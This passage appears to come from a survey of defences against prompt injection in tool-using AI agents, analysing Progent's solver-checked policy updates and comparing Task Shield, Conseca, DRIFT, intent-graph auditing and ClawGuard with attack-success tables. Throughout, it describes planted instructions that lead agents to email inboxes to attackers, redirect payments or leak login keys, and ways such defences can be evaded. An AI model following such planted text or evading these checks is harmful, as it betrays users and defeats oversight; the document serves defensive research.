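In the current version, Shi and colleagues report an ASR below 5% with every policy model they tested. A solver now checks each revision, and any change that would permit a new call needs approval. This addresses the kind of failure seen with Llama and Qwen, where the rules could widen without approval. But the paper changed in other ways, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much of the improvement is due to the solver.

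### How well the rules fit the task

A low ASR doesn't prove that a policy is tight. It only reflects calls that the agent tried to make, and a policy may permit dangerous calls that no attack in the benchmark led to. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this unused privilege directly in *Ajar*. They replayed AgentDojo's reference solution for each task and, at each step, checked whether the defence would allow various calls, both necessary and unnecessary for the task.

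They calculated two main scores from 10,471 such tests. Sufficiency is the share of required calls that the defence allows, averaged over tasks. Over-privilege leakage is the share of unneeded calls that it allows, weighted by the harm they could do:

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that moves money or affects someone else. AgentDojo's grading code could confirm only 27% of the labels marking calls as needed or unneeded. The rest come from fixed rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote.

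They ran Progent with two newer policy models, with updates on and off:

| Policy model | Updates | Leakage | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | on | 0.103 | 90.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | off | 0.161 | 88.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.131 | 85.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.162 | 84.8% |

For comparison, a perfect list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on arguments, had a leakage score of 0.355. Even the first policies scored less than half that, so the policy models' conditions on arguments substantially reduced leakage. Turning updates off raised leakage by 56% with Sonnet 5 and by 24% with Haiku 4.5 but hardly changed sufficiency, so the updates mostly removed permissions the tasks didn't need.

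These figures count each call once, at the earliest step where it appeared. When Sharma and colleagues counted calls at every step, leakage with updates on was only 0.034 for Sonnet 5 and 0.066 for Haiku 4.5, because Progent's rules get tighter as the task goes on.

The policies can still allow incorrect changes, as one banking task shows. A user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces an increase of 100, and the existing payment is 1,100, so the new amount should be 1,200. With either policy model, Progent allowed the correct update, but it also allowed changing the payment to 0 or 0.01, or to 12,000 written as text. This is probably because 1,200 doesn't appear in the request or the notice, so the policy model would have had to combine the notice with the existing payment to write a condition on the amount.

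Progent was also sometimes too strict. With Sonnet 5, it refused about a tenth of the required calls. Yet in live runs without attacks, an agent using Sonnet 4.5 completed 87.6% of tasks both with and without these policies. The agent presumably completed some tasks in other ways, whereas the replay follows one reference solution.

Some refusals depended on the order of the calls. If a task involves reading a notice and listing the scheduled payments, the agent can usually do either first. But an update after the first call may narrow the rules so much that they block a call the agent still needs to make. With Sonnet 5, Sharma and colleagues found 16 legitimate calls that Progent allowed at one point in a task and refused at another, even though both points were on valid routes to the goal.

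The policy model can also write different rules for the same task. Across three runs with identical inputs, Progent's verdicts matched on 92.5% to 95.3% of tool calls, depending on which two runs are compared. The variation comes from the policy model, because the code always enforces a given policy in the same way.

Language models make similar mistakes with permissions for coding agents. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks in which a model decides which files an agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which discusses the results, leading models both left out permissions the task needed and granted ones that were unused or sensitive. Telling such a model to be stricter wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then leave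 out more permissions the task needs. The model has to work out more accurately what the task involves.

### Which objections the solver answers

Villa and colleagues criticised the 2025 design in March 2026, arguing that its guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The August 2025 version had two checks to help. One confirms that each condition suits the type of its argument, for example that a rule refers to an argument's third element only if the argument is a list. The other warns the policy's author when two rules for the same tool can apply to the same call. Neither checks whether a rule matches what the user wanted, so a rule that allows payments to anyone would pass both.

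Villa and colleagues also object to how the rules are updated. They acknowledge that an attacker has to get past two sets of instructions, one for deciding on an update and one for writing it. But security still depends on a language model filtering out malicious instructions, and if the model fails, it may relax the rules. They propose that a separate model evaluate policy updates in isolation from the agent model.

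Progent already gives the policy model its own instructions, and that model can be different from the agent's. Isolating it more strictly could keep a hijacked agent from passing an attacker's words to it through tool calls. But if the policy model reads the tool result, the attacker's text can still mislead it, and if it doesn't, it can't confirm that a proposed recipient is really the landlord.

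The solver in the current version addresses much of the objection to updates. Planted text may still lead the policy model to propose a wider rule, but the change no longer takes effect without approval. How well this protects the agent depends on who or what approves the change.

The solver's check doesn't resolve the objection about correctness, because it compares the new policy with the old one, not with what the user wants. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, an attacker can get paid without any change to the rules. Planted text could also lead the policy model to allow payments only to the attacker's account. The solver would class that change as a narrowing, since the old policy already permitted those payments, and Progent would apply it automatically. Progent would then block the payment to the landlord and allow the one to the attacker.

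## How a solver stops the rules from loosening unnoticed

Before Progent applies a revised policy, it checks whether the new rules would permit any tool call that the current ones block. Ordinary code has to do this, because the model that wrote the revision may have read an attacker's text. Shi and colleagues use an SMT solver for the check because the code can't try every call when even one payment tool accepts endless combinations of recipient and amount.

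An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. For example, given "*a* is a whole number, *a* > 3 and *a* < 5", it returns 4. If the last condition is changed to "*a* < 2", it proves that there is no solution. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the theories are sets of facts about numbers, text or lists that let the solver check conditions without testing values one by one.

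The August 2025 version of Progent already used a solver, Z3, to warn policy writers about overlapping rules. According to Microsoft, which develops Z3, many of the solver's algorithms exploit a duality between finding solutions and finding refutations. When Progent compares a revised policy with the previous one, a solution is a specific call that only the revision permits, and a refutation is a proof that no such call exists.

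Developers also use solvers to check ordinary access rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a verifier for its rule language, CEL. In one example, an AI agent shortens a policy that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. The verifier tests whether the two versions are equivalent, meaning that they permit exactly the same calls. This would catch a missing pair of brackets that opened port 443 outside production. Progent's test is looser, because a revised policy may block more than the old one as long as it permits nothing new.

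### Searching for a newly permitted call

Let *P* be the current policy, *P*′ the proposed revision, and *A*(*P*) the set of calls that *P* permits. The revision is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

so that every call it permits was already permitted. It is an expansion if *A*(*P*′) contains even one call that is not in *A*(*P*). A revision that changes nothing counts as a narrowing.

Each rule names a single tool, so the comparison can go tool by tool. For a given tool, let *p*(*x*) mean that *P* permits a call with arguments *x*. This is true when at least one allow rule matches *x* and no forbid rule does. Let *p*′(*x*) mean the same for *P*′. The solver then looks for arguments that satisfy

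*p*′(*x*) and not *p*(*x*).

If the solver finds a call to any tool that the revision permits and *P* does not, the revision is an expansion. If it proves that no such call exists for any tool, the revision is a narrowing. When *P* has no allow rule for a tool, *p*(*x*) is always false, so a revision that permits any call to that tool is an expansion.

Suppose the current policy lets a banking agent pay the rent:

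`allow send_money when { recipient == "landlord", amount <= 900 }`

The policy model proposes a lower limit but adds a recipient:

`allow send_money when { recipient in ["landlord", "plumber"], amount <= 400 }`

The solver searches for a payment that fits the second rule but not the first. Such a payment must go to someone other than the landlord or exceed 900. The second rule caps it at 400, so it can't exceed 900, and the recipient must be the plumber. A payment of 400 to the plumber meets these conditions, so the revision is an expansion.

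| Payment in whole units | Current policy | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| landlord, 1 to 400 | permits | permits |
| landlord, 401 to 900 | permits | blocks |
| plumber, 1 to 400 | blocks | permits |

The revision removes 500 possible payments and adds 400, so it permits fewer payments overall. It still needs approval, because the lower limit for the landlord does not protect the user from an unwanted payment to the plumber.

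In their overview, Shi and colleagues define an expansion as a change that makes the set of permitted calls "strictly larger", and count every other change as a narrowing. Under that definition, Progent would apply the plumber revision automatically, because neither the old set nor the new one contains the other. When they describe the check in detail, they instead count any change that permits a new call as an expansion, and the guarantee depends on this definition.

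Comparing rules one at a time can give the wrong answer about whether a change narrows or expands the policy. Suppose one rule allows payments of up to 900 to the landlord and another allows payments of up to 50 to the gym. The policy model replaces both with a single rule that allows payments of up to 50 to either recipient. Neither old rule covers the new one alone, but together they do, so the change is a narrowing. Deleting a forbid rule can expand the policy if that rule was blocking calls that an allow rule would otherwise permit. The solver gets both cases right because it compares the effects of the whole policies.

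### The to-do list under five policies

For the to-do list example, Shi and colleagues number the policies so that *P*ᵢ is the one in force when the agent makes its *i*th tool call:

| Policy | Change from the previous policy | Result of the check | Tool call at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₁ | none, as this is the first policy | no check | search for Alice's email |
| *P*₂ | adds reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | expansion | look up the user's Slack handle |
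| *P*₃ | limits Slack messages to `alice` | narrowing | read the 20 latest emails |
| *P*₄ | no change | narrowing | email the inbox to the attacker (blocked) |
| *P*₅ | no change | narrowing | post the summary to Slack |

*P*₁ permits only a search with Alice's address and the subject line the user gave. The to-do list then shows that the agent needs three more tools. *P*₁ has no rules for these tools, so the solver can show that *P*₂ is an expansion by finding any call to one of them that *P*₂ permits. *P*₂ therefore takes effect only after approval.

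*P*₂ lets the agent post to any Slack account, because nobody has looked up the user's handle yet. *P*₃ requires the recipient to be `alice`. The solver searches for a Slack message to `alice` that *P*₂ blocks. None exists, so Progent applies the change automatically.

The attacker's text arrives with the emails at the third step. If the policy model detects the attack, it proposes no change and *P*₄ equals *P*₃. If it doesn't, it may propose a rule that lets the agent send email. The solver identifies this as an expansion, and the approver can reject it. If the model proposes no change or the approver rejects the rule, no rule matches the email the agent tries to send at the fourth step, so Progent blocks it.

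The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. At both the first and third steps, the agent reads an email, and the policy model may then propose access to a new tool. The expansions differ because the user asked the agent to follow Alice's list and didn't ask it to obey strangers, but neither set of rules records this.

An approver that rejects every expansion would keep the agent from emailing the inbox, but it would also reject *P*₂, which the agent needs to look up the Slack handle. If the approver accepted every expansion instead, the agent could finish the user's task, but the email would also go through if the policy model proposed a rule for it. This task therefore needs either an approver that can distinguish the two requests or a policy model that never proposes the email rule.

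### The guarantee and its proof

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. If the approver accepts no expansion between step *i* and a later step *j*, then

*A*(*P*ⱼ) ⊆ *A*(*P*ᵢ).

The proof follows the policy through one update at a time. Let *P*ₖ be the policy at some step in between, and let *P*′ be the proposed revision. There are two possibilities:

1. The solver proves that *P*′ is a narrowing. Progent applies it, so *P*ₖ₊₁ = *P*′ and *A*(*P*ₖ₊₁) ⊆ *A*(*P*ₖ).
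2. The solver finds a newly permitted call. The approver doesn't accept the revision, so *P*ₖ₊₁ = *P*ₖ and the two sets are equal.

Either way, the permitted set at step *k* + 1 lies inside the one at step *k*. Chaining these inclusions from step *i* to step *j* proves the result.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy model, so even if an attacker controlled every word the model wrote, the permitted set couldn't grow without approval. This improves on the August 2025 version, which relied on the model's judgment.

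After an approval, the same argument applies, starting from the approved policy. If *P*ₘ is the last policy that the approver accepted, every later call must be one that *P*ₘ permits. In the example, every call after the first step stays within *P*₂. Someone who approves *P*₂ accepts everything it permits, including messages to any Slack account, because the policy model might never tighten that rule.

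The guarantee doesn't limit how permissive the first policy, *P*₁, can be, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy with more permissions than the task needs.

An approver can still accept a dangerous change, because the solver's example of a newly permitted call may be harmless while other newly permitted calls are not. For instance, a revision that lets the email tool send to any address permits a message to Alice as well as one to the attacker. An approver who saw only the message to Alice could easily accept the change.

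A permitted call can also do harm, since the proof covers only which calls can run. An attacker who can influence the text of the Slack summary could mislead the user without changing the rules.

Narrowing only removes permissions, which is why Shi and colleagues describe it as safe, but removing the wrong permission can stop the task, and the mistake is hard to reverse. If the policy model misreads the Slack profile and limits messages to `alicia`, Progent applies the change immediately. Correcting the recipient to `alice` would then permit a new call, so it needs approval, even though *P*₂ had allowed messages to `alice`. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the task could try to induce this kind of narrowing.

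Progent could avoid this problem by comparing each revision with the last approved policy rather than the current one. It could then restore `alice` automatically, and every call would still stay within what the approver had accepted. But planted text could undo useful restrictions just as easily, for example by causing the policy model to allow Slack messages to everyone again. Shi and colleagues chose the stricter comparison with the current policy, which prevents this but makes honest mistakes harder to fix.

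### Text patterns and undecided results

The proof also depends on the solver correctly checking the same rules that Progent enforces. Rules that limit a number or list accepted names are easy to translate into the solver's conditions, but text patterns (regular expressions) are harder.

A JSON Schema pattern can match anywhere in the text, but Z3's basic regular expression test requires the whole text to match. A translation from JSON Schema to Z3 must therefore allow extra text before and after the pattern.

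An error in translating a rule for the solver could hide an expansion, even if the solver works correctly. Suppose the current rule accepts only the exact recipient `alice`, and a revision accepts any recipient that matches the pattern `alice`. If the translation requires the pattern to match the whole text, the solver finds no difference and reports a narrowing. But the enforcement code would now also accept `malice`, which contains `alice`.

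Microsoft lists methods for regular languages among Z3's features, so the solver can compare many patterns. But Python's patterns include features that go beyond regular languages, such as a reference to text that the pattern matched earlier, and a solver may have no way to express them. Even with simpler patterns, it may run out of time or return "unknown" instead of a solution or a proof.

Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as decidable and deterministic, but they don't say what Progent does when the solver returns no result. The safe choice is to treat the revision as an expansion. At worst, this causes an unnecessary request for approval, or a blocked task if the approver rejects everything. If Progent treated the revision as a narrowing, it would apply the revision even though it might permit a new call, and the first case of the proof would no longer hold. An attacker would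 then have a reason to induce patterns that the solver can't handle.

Policy authors can reduce the risk by using an exact value or a list instead of a pattern when either is enough. For example, a rule can match the user's Slack handle exactly because it is a single known value. A system could also limit the policy model to a small set of pattern features that the solver supports, but the model would then be unable to write some legitimate rules.

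### Four ways to handle an expansion

Whoever deploys Progent can choose the approver. By default, its rule-based approver contacts the user through the command line, but developers can build their own interface. When Progent runs as a proxy, the user answers through the proxy rather than through the agent. Otherwise, a hijacked agent might be able to answer for the user and approve its own request.

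Shi and colleagues tested four settings on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. With no defence, the attack success rate was 39.9%.

| Setting | First policy | Narrowings | Expansions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | accepted automatically | none | none | 2.5% |
| Auto-deny | accepted automatically | applied | rejected | slightly below auto-approve |
| Auto-approve | accepted automatically | applied | accepted | 1.0% |
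| Manual review | reviewed by a person | applied | reviewed by a person | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which lowered the ASR by 37.4 percentage points without any updates. Auto-deny adds only narrowing updates to this setting, so its lower ASR suggests that filling in details such as a recipient's account number blocked some of the remaining attacks. Accepting expansions as well raised the ASR slightly, because some of the wider policies allowed malicious calls, but it let the agent complete more tasks than fixed policies did.

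The result for manual review depends on a very capable reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed someone with strong security awareness who would never leave a payment's recipient unrestricted and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. The malicious addresses in a benchmark are known, but a real user may have to decide whether an unfamiliar account number belongs to their landlord or to an attacker who has copied the landlord's letterhead.

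The reviewer also checked the first policy and could remove individual rules from it. The 0% therefore reflects this check as well as the approval of expansions, and the results don't show how much each contributed. A user who reviewed only the expansions would miss any excessive permissions in the first policy.

Shi and colleagues report that 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. The share of tasks that need an approval may be higher, because a task can have several updates. If each task had five updates and expansions occurred independently, about 27% of tasks would include at least one. The 6% also excludes the initial policy, which a person must check for every task under manual review.

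The percentage also depends on what counts as an update. In the to-do list example, one of the four transitions between policies is an expansion and two change nothing. Leaving out those two would raise the share of expansions from a quarter to a half. If the AgentDojo count includes many unchanged policies, the 6% is less informative about how often a real change needs approval. The burden on the user also depends on how hard each approval is to judge.

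### What the headline results measure

Shi and colleagues use auto-approve as the default in their other experiments. Progent therefore accepted every expansion in the runs that produced their main results, attack success rates of 1.0% on AgentDojo and 3.9% on ASB. The solver could label a revision as an expansion, but the label did not affect what the agent could do, so removing the solver should have left these results about the same.

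They chose this because it simulates a user with little security awareness who approves everything, which makes it a useful worst case for the approver. For AgentDojo, they also left out two other Progent protections, a list of trusted arguments and generic rules for sensitive tools. The low ASR shows that GPT-4o usually wrote suitable rules and seldom granted what the benchmark's attacks needed. The experiment doesn't test monotonic confinement, which holds only while nobody accepts an expansion.

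The newer runs also accepted all expansions by default, so the solver can't be responsible for the improvement across policy models since the August 2025 version. The choice of models is a more likely explanation. The current version's models include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the four policy models whose attack success rate had risen with updates.

A weak policy model would test the solver better than GPT-4o does. With Llama 3.3, the attack success rate was 2.1% without updates and 19.4% with them, so most of the additional successful attacks probably relied on permissions the model added during the task. Auto-deny would have blocked those additions and should have kept the rate close to 2.1%. With GPT-4o, the rate was only 1.0% even when every expansion was accepted, so an approver had far less to prevent.

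## Other defences that derive limits from the user's request

Progent turns the user's request into rules about tools and arguments, and revises them as the agent learns more. Other systems derive different kinds of limits from the request, ranging from a plain list of tools to an ordered plan. They also differ in whether code or a language model checks each call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Friday's meeting in the calendar and email the agenda to Alice. The task needs one tool for searching the calendar and one for sending email. A tool list permits every call to those two tools. A recipient rule adds that emails may only go to Alice. A planned sequence permits one calendar search followed by one email. If the calendar entry contains a planted instruction, these limits affect four malicious calls differently:

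| Malicious call | Tool list | Tool list and recipient rule | Sequence | Sequence and recipient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete the meeting | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| email the agenda to the attacker instead of Alice | permits | blocks | permits | blocks |
| send Alice a second email with a harmful link | permits | permits | blocks | blocks |
| give Alice a false meeting place in the one email | permits | permits | permits | permits |

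The sequence only specifies which tool comes next, so it allows an email to the attacker as well as one to Alice. None of the versions stops the false meeting place, because the request doesn't determine the text of the email. More detailed limits can also block more legitimate calls. For example, if the first calendar search finds nothing, the sequence blocks a second search with a different date.

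### A list of tools

The tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo limits the agent at the coarsest level, that of whole tools. A language model picks the tools the task needs before the agent starts, and code removes the others. The list then stays fixed, and nothing checks the arguments the agent passes to the remaining tools.

Shi and colleagues criticise the filter as too coarse because blocking a whole tool can stop the user's task, while allowing it can let an attack through.

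The evidence on whether the filter stops agents from completing users' tasks is mixed. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. With no attack present, adding the filter raised the number of tasks GPT-4o completed from 67 to 70 but lowered GPT-4o mini's from 66 to 60. GPT-4o's gain came from the Travel suite, where it went from 13 to 18 of 20 tasks, perhaps because it had fewer tools to confuse. In the Workspace suite, it completed three fewer tasks with the filter.

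### A model that judges every call

Jia and colleagues' own defence, Task Shield, uses no list of tools and no written rules. A language model extracts the tasks in the user's message, which in the example are finding the meeting and emailing the agenda to Alice. Whenever the agent proposes a step or a tool returns a result, the model picks out the instructions and tool calls in it. It then scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to each of the user's tasks. For a step *e* and tasks *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the total score is

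*C*(*e*) = *c*(*e*, *t*₁) + *c*(*e*, *t*₂) + …

If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the step as misaligned. It blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's tasks. If the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, the agent still receives the result, with the warning attached.

The model checks whether a step serves the user's task rather than whether it looks harmful, so an innocent tone doesn't help an attacker much. It can also check a tool call's arguments without a specific rule for them. In one example from Jia and colleagues, the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, which doesn't contribute to the task. The model can also handle a to-do list, because each item contributes to the task of completing the list.

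The drawback of this flexibility is that a language model makes every decision, and it judges each step based on a conversation that may include the attacker's text. Any score above zero is also enough to allow a step, so an email that sends the agenda to the attacker might pass by earning a small score for sharing the agenda.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge, Task Shield lowered the ASR on AgentDojo from 47.7% to 2.1%, compared with 6.8% for the tool filter. The agent completed 71 tasks when there was no attack, four more than without a defence. With GPT-4o mini, the ASR fell from 27.2% to 2.2% and the agent still completed 66 tasks. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the shield may do worse with weaker models and is susceptible to adaptive attacks, which they didn't test.

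### A policy written from trusted information

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a language model writes one policy for each request at the start of the task, and code then enforces it. The model reads the request, the tools' documentation and any other information that the developer has chosen to trust. For each command, it specifies whether the agent may run it, which text patterns the arguments must match, and why.

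In Conseca's prototype, an agent that handles files and email on a Linux computer, the trusted information includes the date, the user's email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. With this information, Conseca's first policy can be tighter than Progent's. If a request names Alice without giving her address, Conseca's model may already have the address and can restrict the recipient from the start.

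Developers have to choose this information carefully. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain malicious instructions. File names pose a similar risk if an attacker can choose the name under which an attachment is saved.

The sample policy, for a request to answer urgent work emails, forbids deleting email and permits sending it only from Alice, to an address at `work.com`, with "urgent" in the subject line. But the pattern for the recipient can match anywhere in the address, so it would also accept a longer domain that begins with `work.com`, and deterministic enforcement would apply this mistake every time.

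Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and averaged five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.0 of 20 | no |
| fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 | no |
| fixed, forbids all changes | 0 of 20 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | yes |

The forwarding test used one planted email, which asked for messages about security problems to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in urgent emails. This shows that a policy can depend on the user's request, but one planted email is not enough to estimate an attack success rate.

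Villa and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could split an attack into harmless-looking calls that the policy permits. Conseca checks each call separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise that this is a problem because one email may be fine while a flood of them isn't. They also acknowledge that the policy model can't predict which actions to permit when the user asks the agent to carry out tasks in a manager's email.

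### A planned sequence that can change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles such requests by letting a model approve departures from a plan. It divides the work among three components.

The planner reads the request before the agent reads any outside text. It writes the shortest sequence of tools that should complete the task, plus a checklist of the arguments each tool should receive. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a planted instruction might tell the agent to book one from London to New York instead. The sequence would permit that booking because it uses the same tool, but the checklist wouldn't permit it because the cities are different from those in the request.

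DRIFT's validator compares each tool call with the plan. If the agent departs from the planned sequence, a model labels the tool as one that reads data, changes data or acts on a third party, for instance by sending an email. DRIFT permits extra reads automatically. For the other two types, a model uses the request, the planned sequence and the actual sequence to judge whether the agent is still working on the user's task. If the model approves the call, it runs and becomes part of the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user, which the experiments counted as a refusal.

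The isolator is closer to the older filters. A model reads every tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request, and code masks them before the agent sees the result. Masking can also stop planted text that affects only the agent's final answer, such as text that makes it recommend a particular hotel. No limit on tool calls can catch that kind of attack.

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time, with GPT-4o mini as the agent on AgentDojo:

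| Components in use | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| planner and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| isolator only | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but reduced the agent's clean utility by about a third. Letting a model approve departures from the plan recovered most of that loss but more than doubled the ASR. Adding the isolator then lowered the ASR below what the fixed plan had achieved. DRIFT's best result therefore depends partly on a model recognising planted instructions, a kind of defence that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken.

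With GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 51.7% to 1.7%. These averages give AgentDojo's four suites equal weight although Workspace has far more tasks, so they understate how much DRIFT reduced task completion for GPT-4o mini. That model completed 66 of the 97 tasks without DRIFT and 56 with it, and the whole loss was in Workspace. GPT-4o completed 67 tasks without DRIFT and 70 with it.

The ASR comparison is also flawed. For both models, the Workspace percentages fit a total of 240 attack cases in the runs without DRIFT but 560 in the runs with it, so the two sets of runs evidently used different versions of the benchmark. ASR falls enough in the other three suites that the overall finding should still hold, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

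Li and colleagues also compared DRIFT with the 2025 version of Progent. The two had similar attack success rates with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4o mini the rate was 1.4% for DRIFT and 9.4% for Progent. Li and colleagues suggest that DRIFT gives the model an easier task, since labelling a tool takes less skill than rewriting a policy. In their component test, DRIFT's rate was 5.4% without the isolator, which masks planted text, so masking accounts for about half of the gap and the easier task explains at most the rest.

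### An executable plan

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes a plan once, before the agent reads any tool output. It bases the plan on the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the full list of tools. The plan is an intent graph, a set of goals connected by arrows that show which goals must come first. Each goal has its own permitted tools and conditions on their arguments.

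Code then checks each call against the graph:

1. It finds the goals whose earlier steps are complete.
2. It blocks the call if none of these goals permits the tool.
3. It flags the call if the arguments fail the conditions of every goal that permits the tool.
4. It looks for two further warning signs, a call that would unlock a highly privileged step and a value that also appeared in a recently rejected call.

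In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. When an instruction planted in the event's description leads the agent to try to send an email, the code blocks it because no goal permits that tool. A check typically takes about six microseconds.

The graph is less strict than the planned sequence in the earlier example. By default, the agent may repeat any goal, so the graph would allow a second email to Alice.

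A plan written this early often leaves out something the task needs, and Shavit tries two remedies. One exempts local reads, which only look up the user's own data, because stolen data does no harm until the agent sends it somewhere. The other is a "guardian", a reasoning model that reviews flagged and blocked calls. It reads the request, the plan and the agent's calls, but not the tool results. Because it doesn't see those results, an attacker can reach it only through a call's arguments, but it also can't verify where an argument came from.

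Shavit also switched parts of the graph off to approximate simpler defences. This gives a rare comparison of different levels of detail on the same tasks, although the variants aren't reimplementations of Progent or the other systems. The attacks come from AgentDojo's published logs of GPT-4o, and the results cover 76 tasks:

| What the code checks | ASR | Legitimate tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Same, with local reads exempt |
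|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45.7% | none | none |
| tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | not reported |
| tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.6% |

The attack success rate here depends on whether the code catches the first malicious call that could do harm. Shavit's main figure for the full graph, 3.3%, also counts malicious lookups. Exempting local reads doesn't change the rates in the table, because the code still checks the call that sends or changes something.

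The tool list removed about four-fifths of the successful attacks, and argument conditions removed more than half of the rest. Argument conditions also doubled the share of legitimate tasks with a problem call, but the additional calls were only flagged for review, so the share of tasks with an outright block stayed at 16.2%. Adding order constraints to the tool and argument limits lowered the ASR by another 2.3 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of tasks with a block, to 31.1%, which looks like a poor trade for most assistants.

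Argument conditions might have helped more if the requests had contained more detail. In 61% of goals, the model left the arguments unrestricted, often because the user hadn't supplied the values. Progent's first policies have the same weakness, but its later updates can correct it, whereas Shavit's graph doesn't change.

The exemption for reads depends on classifying tools correctly. Shavit sorted 69 tools by hand and still checked calls to the one that opens web pages, because an agent can leak data by putting it in a web address. Exempting that tool raised the full graph's attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%. DRIFT leaves this classification to a model, so if the model labels a web tool as a read, an attacker could use that tool to leak data.

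When the code checked tools and arguments but exempted local reads, the guardian let through 7 of the 28 legitimate calls that the code had stopped, and none of the 226 harmful ones. The share of legitimate tasks with a stopped call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. Shavit didn't test attacks written to persuade the guardian.

These figures come from replaying logs, not from running an agent. The replay assumes that a blocked agent never finds another way to carry out the attack, which may make the defence look safer than it is. It also counts a blocked legitimate task as a failure, although a live agent might have found another way to finish it. Shavit therefore doesn't claim to outperform AgentDojo's tool filter, which was run with a live agent and had an ASR of 6.5% on the same tasks with no loss of clean utility.

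Shavit tried to settle the matter with live runs of GPT-5.2, but the undefended agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 attack runs. This left nothing for a defence to prevent, so the results mainly apply to older, more easily misled agents.

### Rules that the user reviews

All of these plans and policies can be based on a misreading of the request. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the user correct the rules before the agent calls any tool. It works with OpenClaw, an agent that can browse the web, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. A language model reads the request and proposes which websites, file locations and commands to permit or forbid. The user can edit this list but can't remove the base rules, which protect data such as stored login keys.

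Code then checks each call, blocking it if any part matches a prohibition and running it if every part matches a permission. The user decides whether to allow any other call. An approval in ClawGuard covers one call, whereas accepting an expansion in Progent can permit many future calls.

In one example, the user asks for a summary of three blog posts, saved as `summary.md` in a reports folder. The task rules permit fetching the blog and writing to that folder, but forbid running shell commands. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the command both because the task rules forbid shell commands and because the base rules protect the key.

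In the same illustration, the user named one file, but the rule permits writing anywhere in the reports folder, so a planted instruction could get the agent to overwrite another report. Someone reviewing the rules quickly could easily miss this because the rule names the right folder.

Zhao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On attacks adapted from AgentDojo, the ASR was at most 3.1% without a defence and zero with ClawGuard. Planted instructions in tool descriptions and skill files, which teach an agent how to do a type of task, were much more effective. ClawGuard raised the average share of these attacks that failed:

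| Benchmark | Where the instructions are | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | skill files | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP Security Bench | tool descriptions and responses | 75.9% | 94.2% |

Tool descriptions are a difficult case for any defence that sets its limits in advance. The model reads planted text in an email after it has written the rules, but it may read a poisoned tool description before it writes them. Shavit avoids the problem by assuming that the tool list is trustworthy.

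Zhao and colleagues also state that ClawGuard stopped every attack on three benchmarks of planted content. Their detailed results, however, show that it missed six attacks on one of them, InjecAgent (five with DeepSeek-V3.2 and one with Qwen3.5).

In the security tests, the software refused every call that needed approval, so no person made decisions. The results therefore show how well the rules work with a strict default, but not whether users would notice a bad rule or refuse a malicious call. On separate tests of web, operating-system and coding tasks, agents with the same default kept 87.4% of their normal task completion. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%.

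### Which systems can loosen their limits

Shi and colleagues argue that Conseca and DRIFT both rely on a language model to generate policies "without deterministic verification". They add that neither can provide monotonic confinement, Progent's guarantee that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval. Whether this is right depends on what each system can change after the agent starts:

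| System | Can the limits loosen during the task? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | no | nothing to decide |
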